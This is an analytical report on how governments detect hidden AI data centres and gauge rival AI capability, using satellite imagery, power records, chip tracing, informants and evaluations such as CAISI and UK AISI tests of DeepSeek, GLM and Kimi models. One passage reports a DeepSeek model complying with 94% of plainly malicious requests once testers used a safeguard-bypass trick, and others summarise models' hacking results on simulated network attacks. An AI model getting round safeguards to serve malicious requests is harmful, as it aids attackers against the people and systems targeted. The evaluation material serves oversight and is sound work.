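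Cooling matters so much for detection because a data centre can be small, with about 2,000 square metres being enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a modest building looks unusual. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no such towers, and nothing else on the outside distinguishes it from a hotel.

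The boundary at 10 MW depends heavily on one piece of open research. Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and the owners of these sites were not hiding them. A search of a whole country would also produce false leads. To take invented numbers, if the software examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, while the whole world probably has only between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW.

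Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They cannot rule out that a state deliberately hiding a data centre could conceal one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger would be difficult to hide. All of these are engineering estimates from public data. They do not come from trials against a real hidden site, so "mostly detectable" is not a measured success rate.

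### Electricity

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A data centre training a model draws a high and nearly constant load around the clock, which would show up in a power company's records.

Estimates differ on how much power a given number of chips needs. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW by themselves and about 150 MW with their servers and network. A 2025 estimate put the total at about 130 MW, and the rule of one kilowatt per chip gives 100 MW. The Chinese site in Epoch's example needs 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who knew that a site drew exactly 150 MW could therefore estimate its capacity at anywhere from about 83,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the ratio used.

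An analyst who found a large, constant electricity load would first have to be sure that it was a data centre. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines, which are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A load as small as 0.1 MW would not stand out among those of millions of ordinary American businesses.

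Power companies also seldom hand their records to a foreign government, so someone would have to steal them. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as one way to get grid data. They cite a less intrusive precedent, in which economists compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. An analyst looking for a secret data centre would have no such official figure to check, unless the owner had declared a smaller facility.

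Electricity and imagery are more useful together. A plain warehouse that draws 10 MW deserves a closer look, and so does a building with a lot of cooling and no known customer. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two signs as independent, which would let an analyst multiply their likelihood ratios. This seems reasonable for a 10 MW site, but combining the signs helps much less at 1 MW, where both are weaker for the same reason.

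### Data centres under the sea

Teague and colleagues studied underwater data centres because some researchers had suggested they could be used to evade a treaty. The few that exist are tiny by AI standards. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Microsoft's cylinder drew 0.24 MW, whereas a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW and perhaps 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any fully submerged capsule that outsiders have verified.

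Such a cluster would be hard to find once it was working. At the depth of today's capsules, its heat would usually change the sea surface temperature by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. An underwater microphone might pick up the 100 or 120 hertz hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships' generators, wind farms, offshore platforms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. The microphone would also probably have to be inside the other state's territorial waters.

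Construction would be much easier to notice. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Commercial ships also carry transponders that report their position. At most a few dozen shipyards could build the capsules. Repairs would attract attention too, because ships would have to keep returning to the site. Many faults in such clusters need somebody to unplug and reseat a part by hand, and when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

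The paper concludes that a state would be less likely to hide a cluster at sea than on land, though its calculations are rough and its noise estimate could be out by 15 decibels either way. A cluster on land, like one at sea, is probably easier to detect during construction than in operation, because satellites can no longer see cleared ground or open roofs once a data centre is finished. A government that starts looking after construction may therefore have missed the best evidence.

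### Chips and money

Analysts can also try to trace where chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* uses for the same ownership data, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. A newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so the number of physical chips is probably lower.

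That leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of them to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving roughly a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is loose. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the load at which satellites start to detect data centres well. It would be very hard to miss, but the same chips spread over 100 sites would be much harder to find. The limit also comes from subtracting one large estimate from another. If Epoch's world total were 5% too low, another million H100-equivalents would be uncounted.

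Epoch has to estimate who owns the chips because sellers seldom publish lists of buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that revenue among the likely companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company says it spent on equipment. This should work well for the five American companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing, because they publish accounts, but less well for a defence ministry, which does not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that the data shows who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading developers use chips that belong to someone else. The chips' locations are even less certain. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million, though it was never meant to include small ones.

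Customs records can show a sudden rise in chip imports to a region whose known data centres do not need them. The rise might have an innocent explanation, such as a cloud company preparing to expand or a dealer stocking up before new export controls. Customs records would not show smuggled chips or chips that China makes itself. The American State Department checks some exports of military equipment before and after shipment through its Blue Lantern programme, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI hardware.

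Banks can notice large or unusual payments. In the early 2010s, one bank's report of suspicious activity led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Payments for AI chips are harder to judge, because a legitimate start-up may also have no history and suddenly spend large sums on hardware. Financial records would help most when an analyst already suspected a particular buyer.

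*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and counting buildings may mislead because new training methods increasingly allow separate sites to work together on one model. Tracking chips is easier for the United States than for China. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them, and three South Korean and American companies make the special memory. American officials can ask these companies for information and expect some help. Chinese analysts would have to depend more on published accounts, although those of American companies reveal a good deal.

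Researchers using public sources may be ahead of some governments in monitoring AI computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and use ways to monitor it without other countries' cooperation. This suggests it thinks the agencies don't yet do this well enough, though if they did, they would have good reason to keep it secret.

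### Researchers and informants

Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing the leading models. An intelligence service could follow many of them through job changes, conference programmes and friends. If 50 specialists in the same technique left their universities within a few months, somebody would probably notice. But they may have joined a start-up that keeps its work secret from competitors, which is common in this industry.

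An informant inside the project can establish its purpose, which no other sign described here can do reliably. Wasil et al. and Scher both cite the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million. The comparison is rather optimistic for espionage, because employees of an American bank have lawyers and legal protection, whereas an engineer who passes military secrets to a foreign power risks prison or worse. Scher suggests that asylum for the informant's family might help.

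Projects with more insiders are more likely to leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each insider has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of talking to a foreign service in a given year. The chance that at least one talks is then about 63% with 1,000 insiders and about 10% with 100. In a real project, the insiders' chances would move together, because tighter security would lower them all and a scandal would raise them all.

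This source may weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, since a project could then employ fewer people. The early stages of research already leave few physical traces. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more computing power and would be easier to notice.

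### Whether a large secret project would be found

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to the rest.

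In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The team behind the scenario thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of that size, even without the reliable lie detectors imagined for later years. It is less sure of this than of what those later tools could do. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team writes that colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". A reader's comment beneath it quotes the team's more detailed estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The team put an 80% chance on the true figure falling in that range.

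These figures assume a treaty under which both governments send auditors to chip factories and inspectors to data centres. A government working alone would find less. Even a small percentage of undetected chips can provide a lot of computing power, since 1.5% is about 300,000 H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million, and 3 million out of 200 million. A project that leaves no unambiguous evidence may still leave plenty of ambiguous evidence, and officials would have to decide whether to act on it.

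### When a smaller cluster can do the same work

Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would give an uncertain measure of what its AI can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Suppose that in 2026 a developer needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, running for three months, to train a model that can break into a power grid. If better methods divide the computing needed by 3 each year, the same three-month run will need about 11,000 in 2028 (100,000 ÷ 3²). If they divide it by 6 each year, it will need about 2,800 (100,000 ÷ 6²). At one kilowatt each, those clusters would draw about 11 MW and 2.8 MW. Satellites could probably still find the larger cluster, but the smaller one is in the range where Clymer's software detected nothing.

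The yearly rate is uncertain, and small differences in it compound. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range means the computing needed fell by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At the slow end, the developer would still need about 31,000 H100-equivalents after two years, a cluster that would be fairly easy to see. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the computing needed for hacking could fall at a different rate. Scher also notes evidence that some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a developer with a small cluster might save less than these rates imply.

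A developer that keeps all 100,000 chips can also use better methods to train a much better model, so a very large data centre is still a reasonable sign that its owner could be near the frontier. The absence of one is weaker evidence that a developer is far from the frontier, and it gets weaker every year. If analysts reported in 2026 that a neighbour had no cluster large enough to train the grid-breaking model, their minister should not still rely on that report in 2028.

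### Beijing Military City

China is building a military complex on some 1,500 acres about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing. Babel's *China is building a military command center in Beijing*, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that main construction began in mid-2024 and that American intelligence calls the site Beijing Military City. It is expected to be at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. American officials believe holes at the site will become bunkers for China's leaders. Taiwan News reports that Renny Babiarz, a former American imagery analyst, saw "several possible underground facilities" linked by possible passageways, but said he needed more information.

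Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the site could also hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The site is very large and has room to grow. A nearby lake could provide cooling, and a command bunker would explain the guards. Developers also prefer to train a large model in one place, because chips at separate sites lose time waiting for each other's results. Webster says that he is not a specialist and that his preliminary review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He adds that a government with a secret AGI programme would try to conceal the evidence.

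Almost everything on Webster's list would also be there if the site were only a headquarters. Command centres are large and heavily guarded, and planners like to put them deep underground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 2% belief that the site contains an AGI project, and that features like these are 1.2 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Her belief should rise to about 2.4%. Webster's remark about concealment is true, but it is no substitute for evidence. Analysts who attributed every empty site in Iraq to concealment were wrong.

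The idea is also open to some doubt, because China has hundreds of ordinary data centres where another large cluster would attract little notice, and American intelligence was already studying this site closely. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 100 MW and a great deal of cooling. Webster's argument would be considerably stronger if later images showed a substation and chillers much bigger than a headquarters could use, and stronger still if chip shipments or well-known AI researchers turned up there. A few racks of AI chips would be much weaker evidence, because any modern command centre is likely to have some.

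## What publications, released models and government tests reveal

Many AI developers publish papers about their models, and Chinese developers often publish the models themselves, so a foreign government can judge these models more directly than it could by counting chips. DeepSeek had been publishing both papers and models for more than a year when its R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025, which makes the case a good test of whether governments take warning from public evidence about AI in peacetime.

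### DeepSeek before January 2025

Chinese journalists published admiring profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, the year it was founded. According to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay published by The Cipher Brief in early 2025, the profiles described the company's ambition to build AGI and its 1,950-square-metre office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls stopped their sale to China. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, which reimburses AI developers for up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) of computing a year, so an analyst who followed Chinese subsidies had another reason to look there.

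Much of this was also true of other Chinese start-ups, but the evidence about DeepSeek grew stronger in 2024. In May it released V2, which was so cheap to use that larger Chinese companies cut their prices. On 20 November it released a preview of R1 and reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview on hard mathematics problems. A week later the newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of an interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that his problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. DeepSeek released V3 in December.

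SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had written about DeepSeek several times, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024. Yet senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to The Cipher Brief. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release of R1, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. The next day his press secretary said that the National Security Council was looking into what it meant for national security. In April Lofgren (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told a hearing that V3 and R1 had awakened many Americans to the threat to their country's lead, and that the committee had understood this threat during the previous Congress.

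### Why the signs did not become a warning

An essay in The Cipher Brief treats the case as an intelligence failure because, if policymakers were surprised, the agencies had presumably not gone beyond initial research to tell them what DeepSeek had achieved and why it mattered. The essay acknowledges that most of the agencies' work is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies knew.

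Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress reached a similar view in testimony to the House Science Committee (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He said DeepSeek surprised the US government even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. In January 2025 the government had no analysis of its own and had to start from DeepSeek's account of its model. Huawei had also surprised American officials in 2023 by releasing a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than they expected. Fist blamed a shortage of technical staff. He wanted a team, perhaps at NIST, that would hire people who had worked on frontier models and predict what unreleased foreign models could do. Those people are often in their twenties, whereas the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45.

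Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says the release surprised investors and the CIA (Economy and Zegart, 2025). But she says that when she met with Stanford's AI faculty a couple of weeks later, none of them had been surprised, because they had been following DeepSeek for a couple of years.

These accounts are compatible, because the people who understood the evidence did not have the job of warning the government. But the professors' lack of surprise is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Zegart heard about it only after the event and does not mention any written predictions. A professor could also have expected a good model from DeepSeek without expecting it to be so cheap. By Fist's figures, V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as an American model of similar quality from eight months earlier. He also says the cost of a given level of performance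 falls about fourfold each year, which would have made V3 only about 2.5 times cheaper. He still describes V3 as not far off the trend, which seems too generous to the people who missed it.

Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Zegart offered another explanation in an article for Fox News. American spy agencies collect foreign intelligence and have never developed a good way to compare foreign technology with their own country's. An analyst who read the R1 preview's scores in November 2024 could not have said how worrying they were without knowing how o1 worked and how hard it had been to build. People at OpenAI knew, but the analyst could not easily ask them. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts who want to contact American companies face "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" because the agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. Mahnken found that intelligence services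 recognise an innovation more easily if their own side is exploring it too, but in this case only American companies were exploring it, not the spy agencies.

Rice and Zegart call DeepSeek a near miss because they doubt that it gave China a lasting advantage. Officials recognised the capability within about a week of R1's release, without any military use, but the American government did not publish its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models until 30 September 2025, more than eight months after the release.

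### Following research, and noticing when it stops

Governments have long read each other's scientific literature systematically. In 1952 the Soviet Union set up an institute to summarise foreign research, and China founded one in 1956. For AI, analysts would first list the laboratories and authors worth following, then collect their papers, code and job advertisements. Someone with technical training would pick out the claims that would matter if true, and try to reproduce them or ask a laboratory at home whether they were plausible. The analysts should also decide beforehand which results to report to a minister. Otherwise a claim like the one DeepSeek made in November 2024 can go unreported because nobody is sure it is important enough.

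Zegart's own study shows how much the names on a paper can reveal. A research assistant used AI tools to find information about 201 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five papers. More than half of the 201 had never trained outside China. Only 49 had spent time in the United States, most of them for a single year. The assumption that China's best AI researchers trained in America would have been wrong about this company. Most of the papers came out in 2024, so an intelligence agency could have done much of this work before R1 appeared.

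Papers can also reveal military interest. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at an army academy, had described a military model they built from Meta's open-weight Llama. Fist cited the report in his testimony. Such a paper is good evidence that somebody in the army wants the tool, but weaker evidence that any unit uses it.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from a halt in American publications that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. In 1940, as a young researcher, he had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he went to a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He took this to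 mean that the subject had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to tell him about the bomb work he suspected.

Flerov was right, though Stalin's government had better sources. Soviet spies had obtained British reports about a uranium bomb in autumn 1941, so his letter may have had little influence on the decision to resume nuclear research in September 1942.

Flerov's inference was strong because physicists normally published quickly. The silence covered one promising subject, began at several laboratories at about the same time, and included people who were plainly still at work. Such a silence was perhaps 60% likely if there was a secret project and 2% likely if there was not, a likelihood ratio of 30. AI researchers stop publishing far more often. Zegart complains that American companies no longer publish what they find or let their employees talk about it. Today, a group of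 specialists might be 60% likely to stop publishing if they had joined a military project and 40% likely if they had joined or started a company, a ratio of only 1.5.

Silence from a Chinese laboratory could be more informative, since several still publish detailed accounts of their work. If DeepSeek stopped publishing about hacking but kept publishing about mathematics, an analyst should take notice. She should also check whether it had a new product to sell, because commercial secrecy could explain the change.

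### How a government tests a foreign model

Analysts can avoid much of this guesswork if the rival releases a model's weights. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests to check that it had set the model up properly. Then it gave V4 and several American models nine sets of problems in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to these tests beforehand, so it could not drop any on which the American models scored badly. Two of the sets were not public. This matters because a model may have been trained on published problems, in which case its score overstates its ability.

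To combine the scores, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each problem has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the problem is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and converts each ability to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a problem that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

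CAISI then compared V4's score with those of older American models. V4 scored closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put V4 about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only about two months.

The two sides had used different tests. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished software test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hacking problems, V4 scored an estimated 32%, against 71%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or V4 may be worse at long practical tasks. A government worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking result than from the average.

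CAISI also answers to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's September 2025 announcement of CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, quoted him as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

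The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a news report on the V4 evaluation, suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, whereas an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. The criticism justifies seeking a second opinion, but it does not show that the eight-month figure is wrong. CAISI has published its scores and formula, so other testers can at least repeat the public tests.

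### What the tests have found

Britain's AI Security Institute also assessed models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026. It estimated that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

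The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to eight that would normally require someone with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as two American models released four months earlier, and V4 about as well as one released five months earlier. The second kind simulated an attack on a whole network, and included the 32-step range that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as a model released just under seven months earlier, and V4 did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier when it was released.

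UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A model that gets stuck may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But the tests may understate what the Chinese models can do, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them, and an army that wanted to use one would probably try harder.

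| Chinese model | What was tested | Tester | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | CAISI | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 months |
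| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | UK AISI | Just under 7 months |

The estimates for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's July assessment, which found the model comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. The British and American estimates of four months agree closely, but the two bodies work together and may make some of the same mistakes.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. An earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, and it solved 40% of the problems on one hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5. K3 was a bigger improvement. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared seven days later, before the planned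 release of the model's weights. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The testers also gave K3 a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that would let an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while K3 managed none. The set of tests was small, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited what the testers could run. Still, a government that had depended on DeepSeek's own claims in January 2025 could now get test results for a new Chinese model within a week.

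The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. Its study put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese translation of the study, appeared on the business site Huxiu in September with a warning to read it critically. Chinese readers could therefore learn for free what American analysts thought of Chinese AI.

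By the autumn of 2026, published estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI were hard to reconcile. On 9 October the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3%, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). On 20 November members of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as hacking. A week later Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to nine months.

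These claims do not all contradict each other. A percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition and 39 points behind on hacking, and neither number converts directly into months. A country can also fall behind on average while catching up in one field. A minister who asks how far behind China is should expect several answers, and should also ask which attacks the model could carry out that her own networks could not withstand.

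### Whether a released model is a rival's best

Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, doubts that released models show all that China's developers can do. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He thought Americans should always assume this.

Defence planners are sensible to prepare for a somewhat better model than they have seen, since they will seldom regret it. But assuming that such a model exists is a poor way to estimate what China has, because analysts who always assume a hidden model will stay worried whatever the tests show. Qian describes a similar problem in Washington in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Evaluations have kept showing Chinese models behind, but many people are still shocked by DeepSeek and worry that China has a secret advantage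 that the tests miss. She thinks they often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into comparable computing.

Qian is arguing against people who cite China as a reason not to slow American AI development. Her point about resources is convincing, but it cannot rule out a hidden model, because American companies have already held models back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anyone judging the company by its best public model, Opus 4.6, would have underestimated its capabilities.

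Holding models back also distorts lags measured by release date. A Chinese model might match an American one released eight months earlier. If the Chinese developer had held its model for four months before release and the American developer had held its own for one, the Chinese developer was only five months behind (8 − 4 + 1). If the American developer had waited four months and the Chinese developer one, the gap was 11 months (8 − 1 + 4). Testers know the release dates but can usually only guess how long each developer held its model back.

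In the summer of 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three scenarios in which a Chinese laboratory builds a model as capable as Mythos. In the first, Z.ai publishes the weights as usual and the authorities deal with the consequences. In the second, ministries and large state companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. The public gets a weakened version months later. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself indefinitely, and foreigners hear only rumours until a wave of cyberattacks begins in countries with poor defences.

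Three of the newsletter's writers considered the third scenario the least likely, at 10% to 20%. A fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45%. She pointed out that China had hidden its early nuclear programme and whole industrial cities from foreign intelligence, and that a model would be easier to hide, since nobody has a confident estimate of China's computing capacity. China's star AI researchers would be the main obstacle to secrecy, because they are few, they know each other, and many have lived abroad.

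Foreign testers couldn't examine a secret model, and a public version of it could mislead them. If Z.ai released a deliberately weakened version, CAISI could measure that version perfectly and still be wrong about what the state had. India seems to have made a similar mistake with the export version of the PL-15 missile. Testers might notice that a model was much worse at hacking than its other skills would suggest, but that could have an innocent cause, and they would need an informant or other evidence to tell whether the weakness was deliberate.

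So far the evidence favours the first scenario. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If that is right, a Chinese company openly released a capability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. The comparison covers only part of what Mythos could do, and it comes from a competitor of Z.ai. But a government determined to keep such abilities to itself would probably not have allowed the model's release. The committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, so the next one may be harder to test.

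### Copying a model through its answers

American developers sometimes learn about Chinese laboratories from their own customer records. A laboratory can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones, but most forbid customers to build competing models this way.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such extraction in February 2026, as Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute noted in testimony to Congress. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to the House committee on China. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training,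 and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Such evidence would be useful to an intelligence service because it can show what a foreign laboratory is trying to teach a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the accusation. DeepSeek had already responded to a similar charge about R1 when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers said that they had not trained R1 by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other AI systems. When the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property after the release of Kimi K3, China's Commerce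 Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response, according to NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*.

Outsiders cannot easily judge these accusations, because the accusing companies hold the records and compete with the companies they accuse. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations have found the same use of proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which makes the general charge more credible. The committee also claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on extraction, but this is harder to establish because records of copying do not show how much a model gained from it.

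Whether the claim is true matters for forecasting, because if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying, they should struggle to match an ability that American companies have not put on sale. K3's failure to turn any of the 41 browser flaws into a full attack is consistent with this, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. The report about Zhipu's September model is evidence against it, although by then Zhipu could have learned from newer American models on public sale. Neither case clearly shows how much withholding a model delays its imitators.

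### How Beijing learned of Mythos

Chinese officials learned of Mythos when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. The company gave a limited version to organisations including Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could repair their software. Anthropic doesn't officially offer its models in China, but many programmers there use them. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* recounts that Chinese technology writers reacted with slightly grudging respect and that few doubted the company's claims.

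China had some reason to believe Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Anthropic said the model had found and patched a flaw that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. Anyone can read FFmpeg's code, so experts in Beijing could check that the flaw was real, though not how much people had helped to find it. The British government had also tested Mythos itself, and its published results provided further evidence. Chinese testers could not test Mythos, whereas American testers could download GLM-5.2.

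Chinese institutions had started to respond by the summer. In late June, *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) described security companies and leading universities building AI agents and training specialists to counter attacks by models like Mythos. Part of Beijing's first reaction to the American capability was to protect China's own models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in July to discuss restricting access to them.

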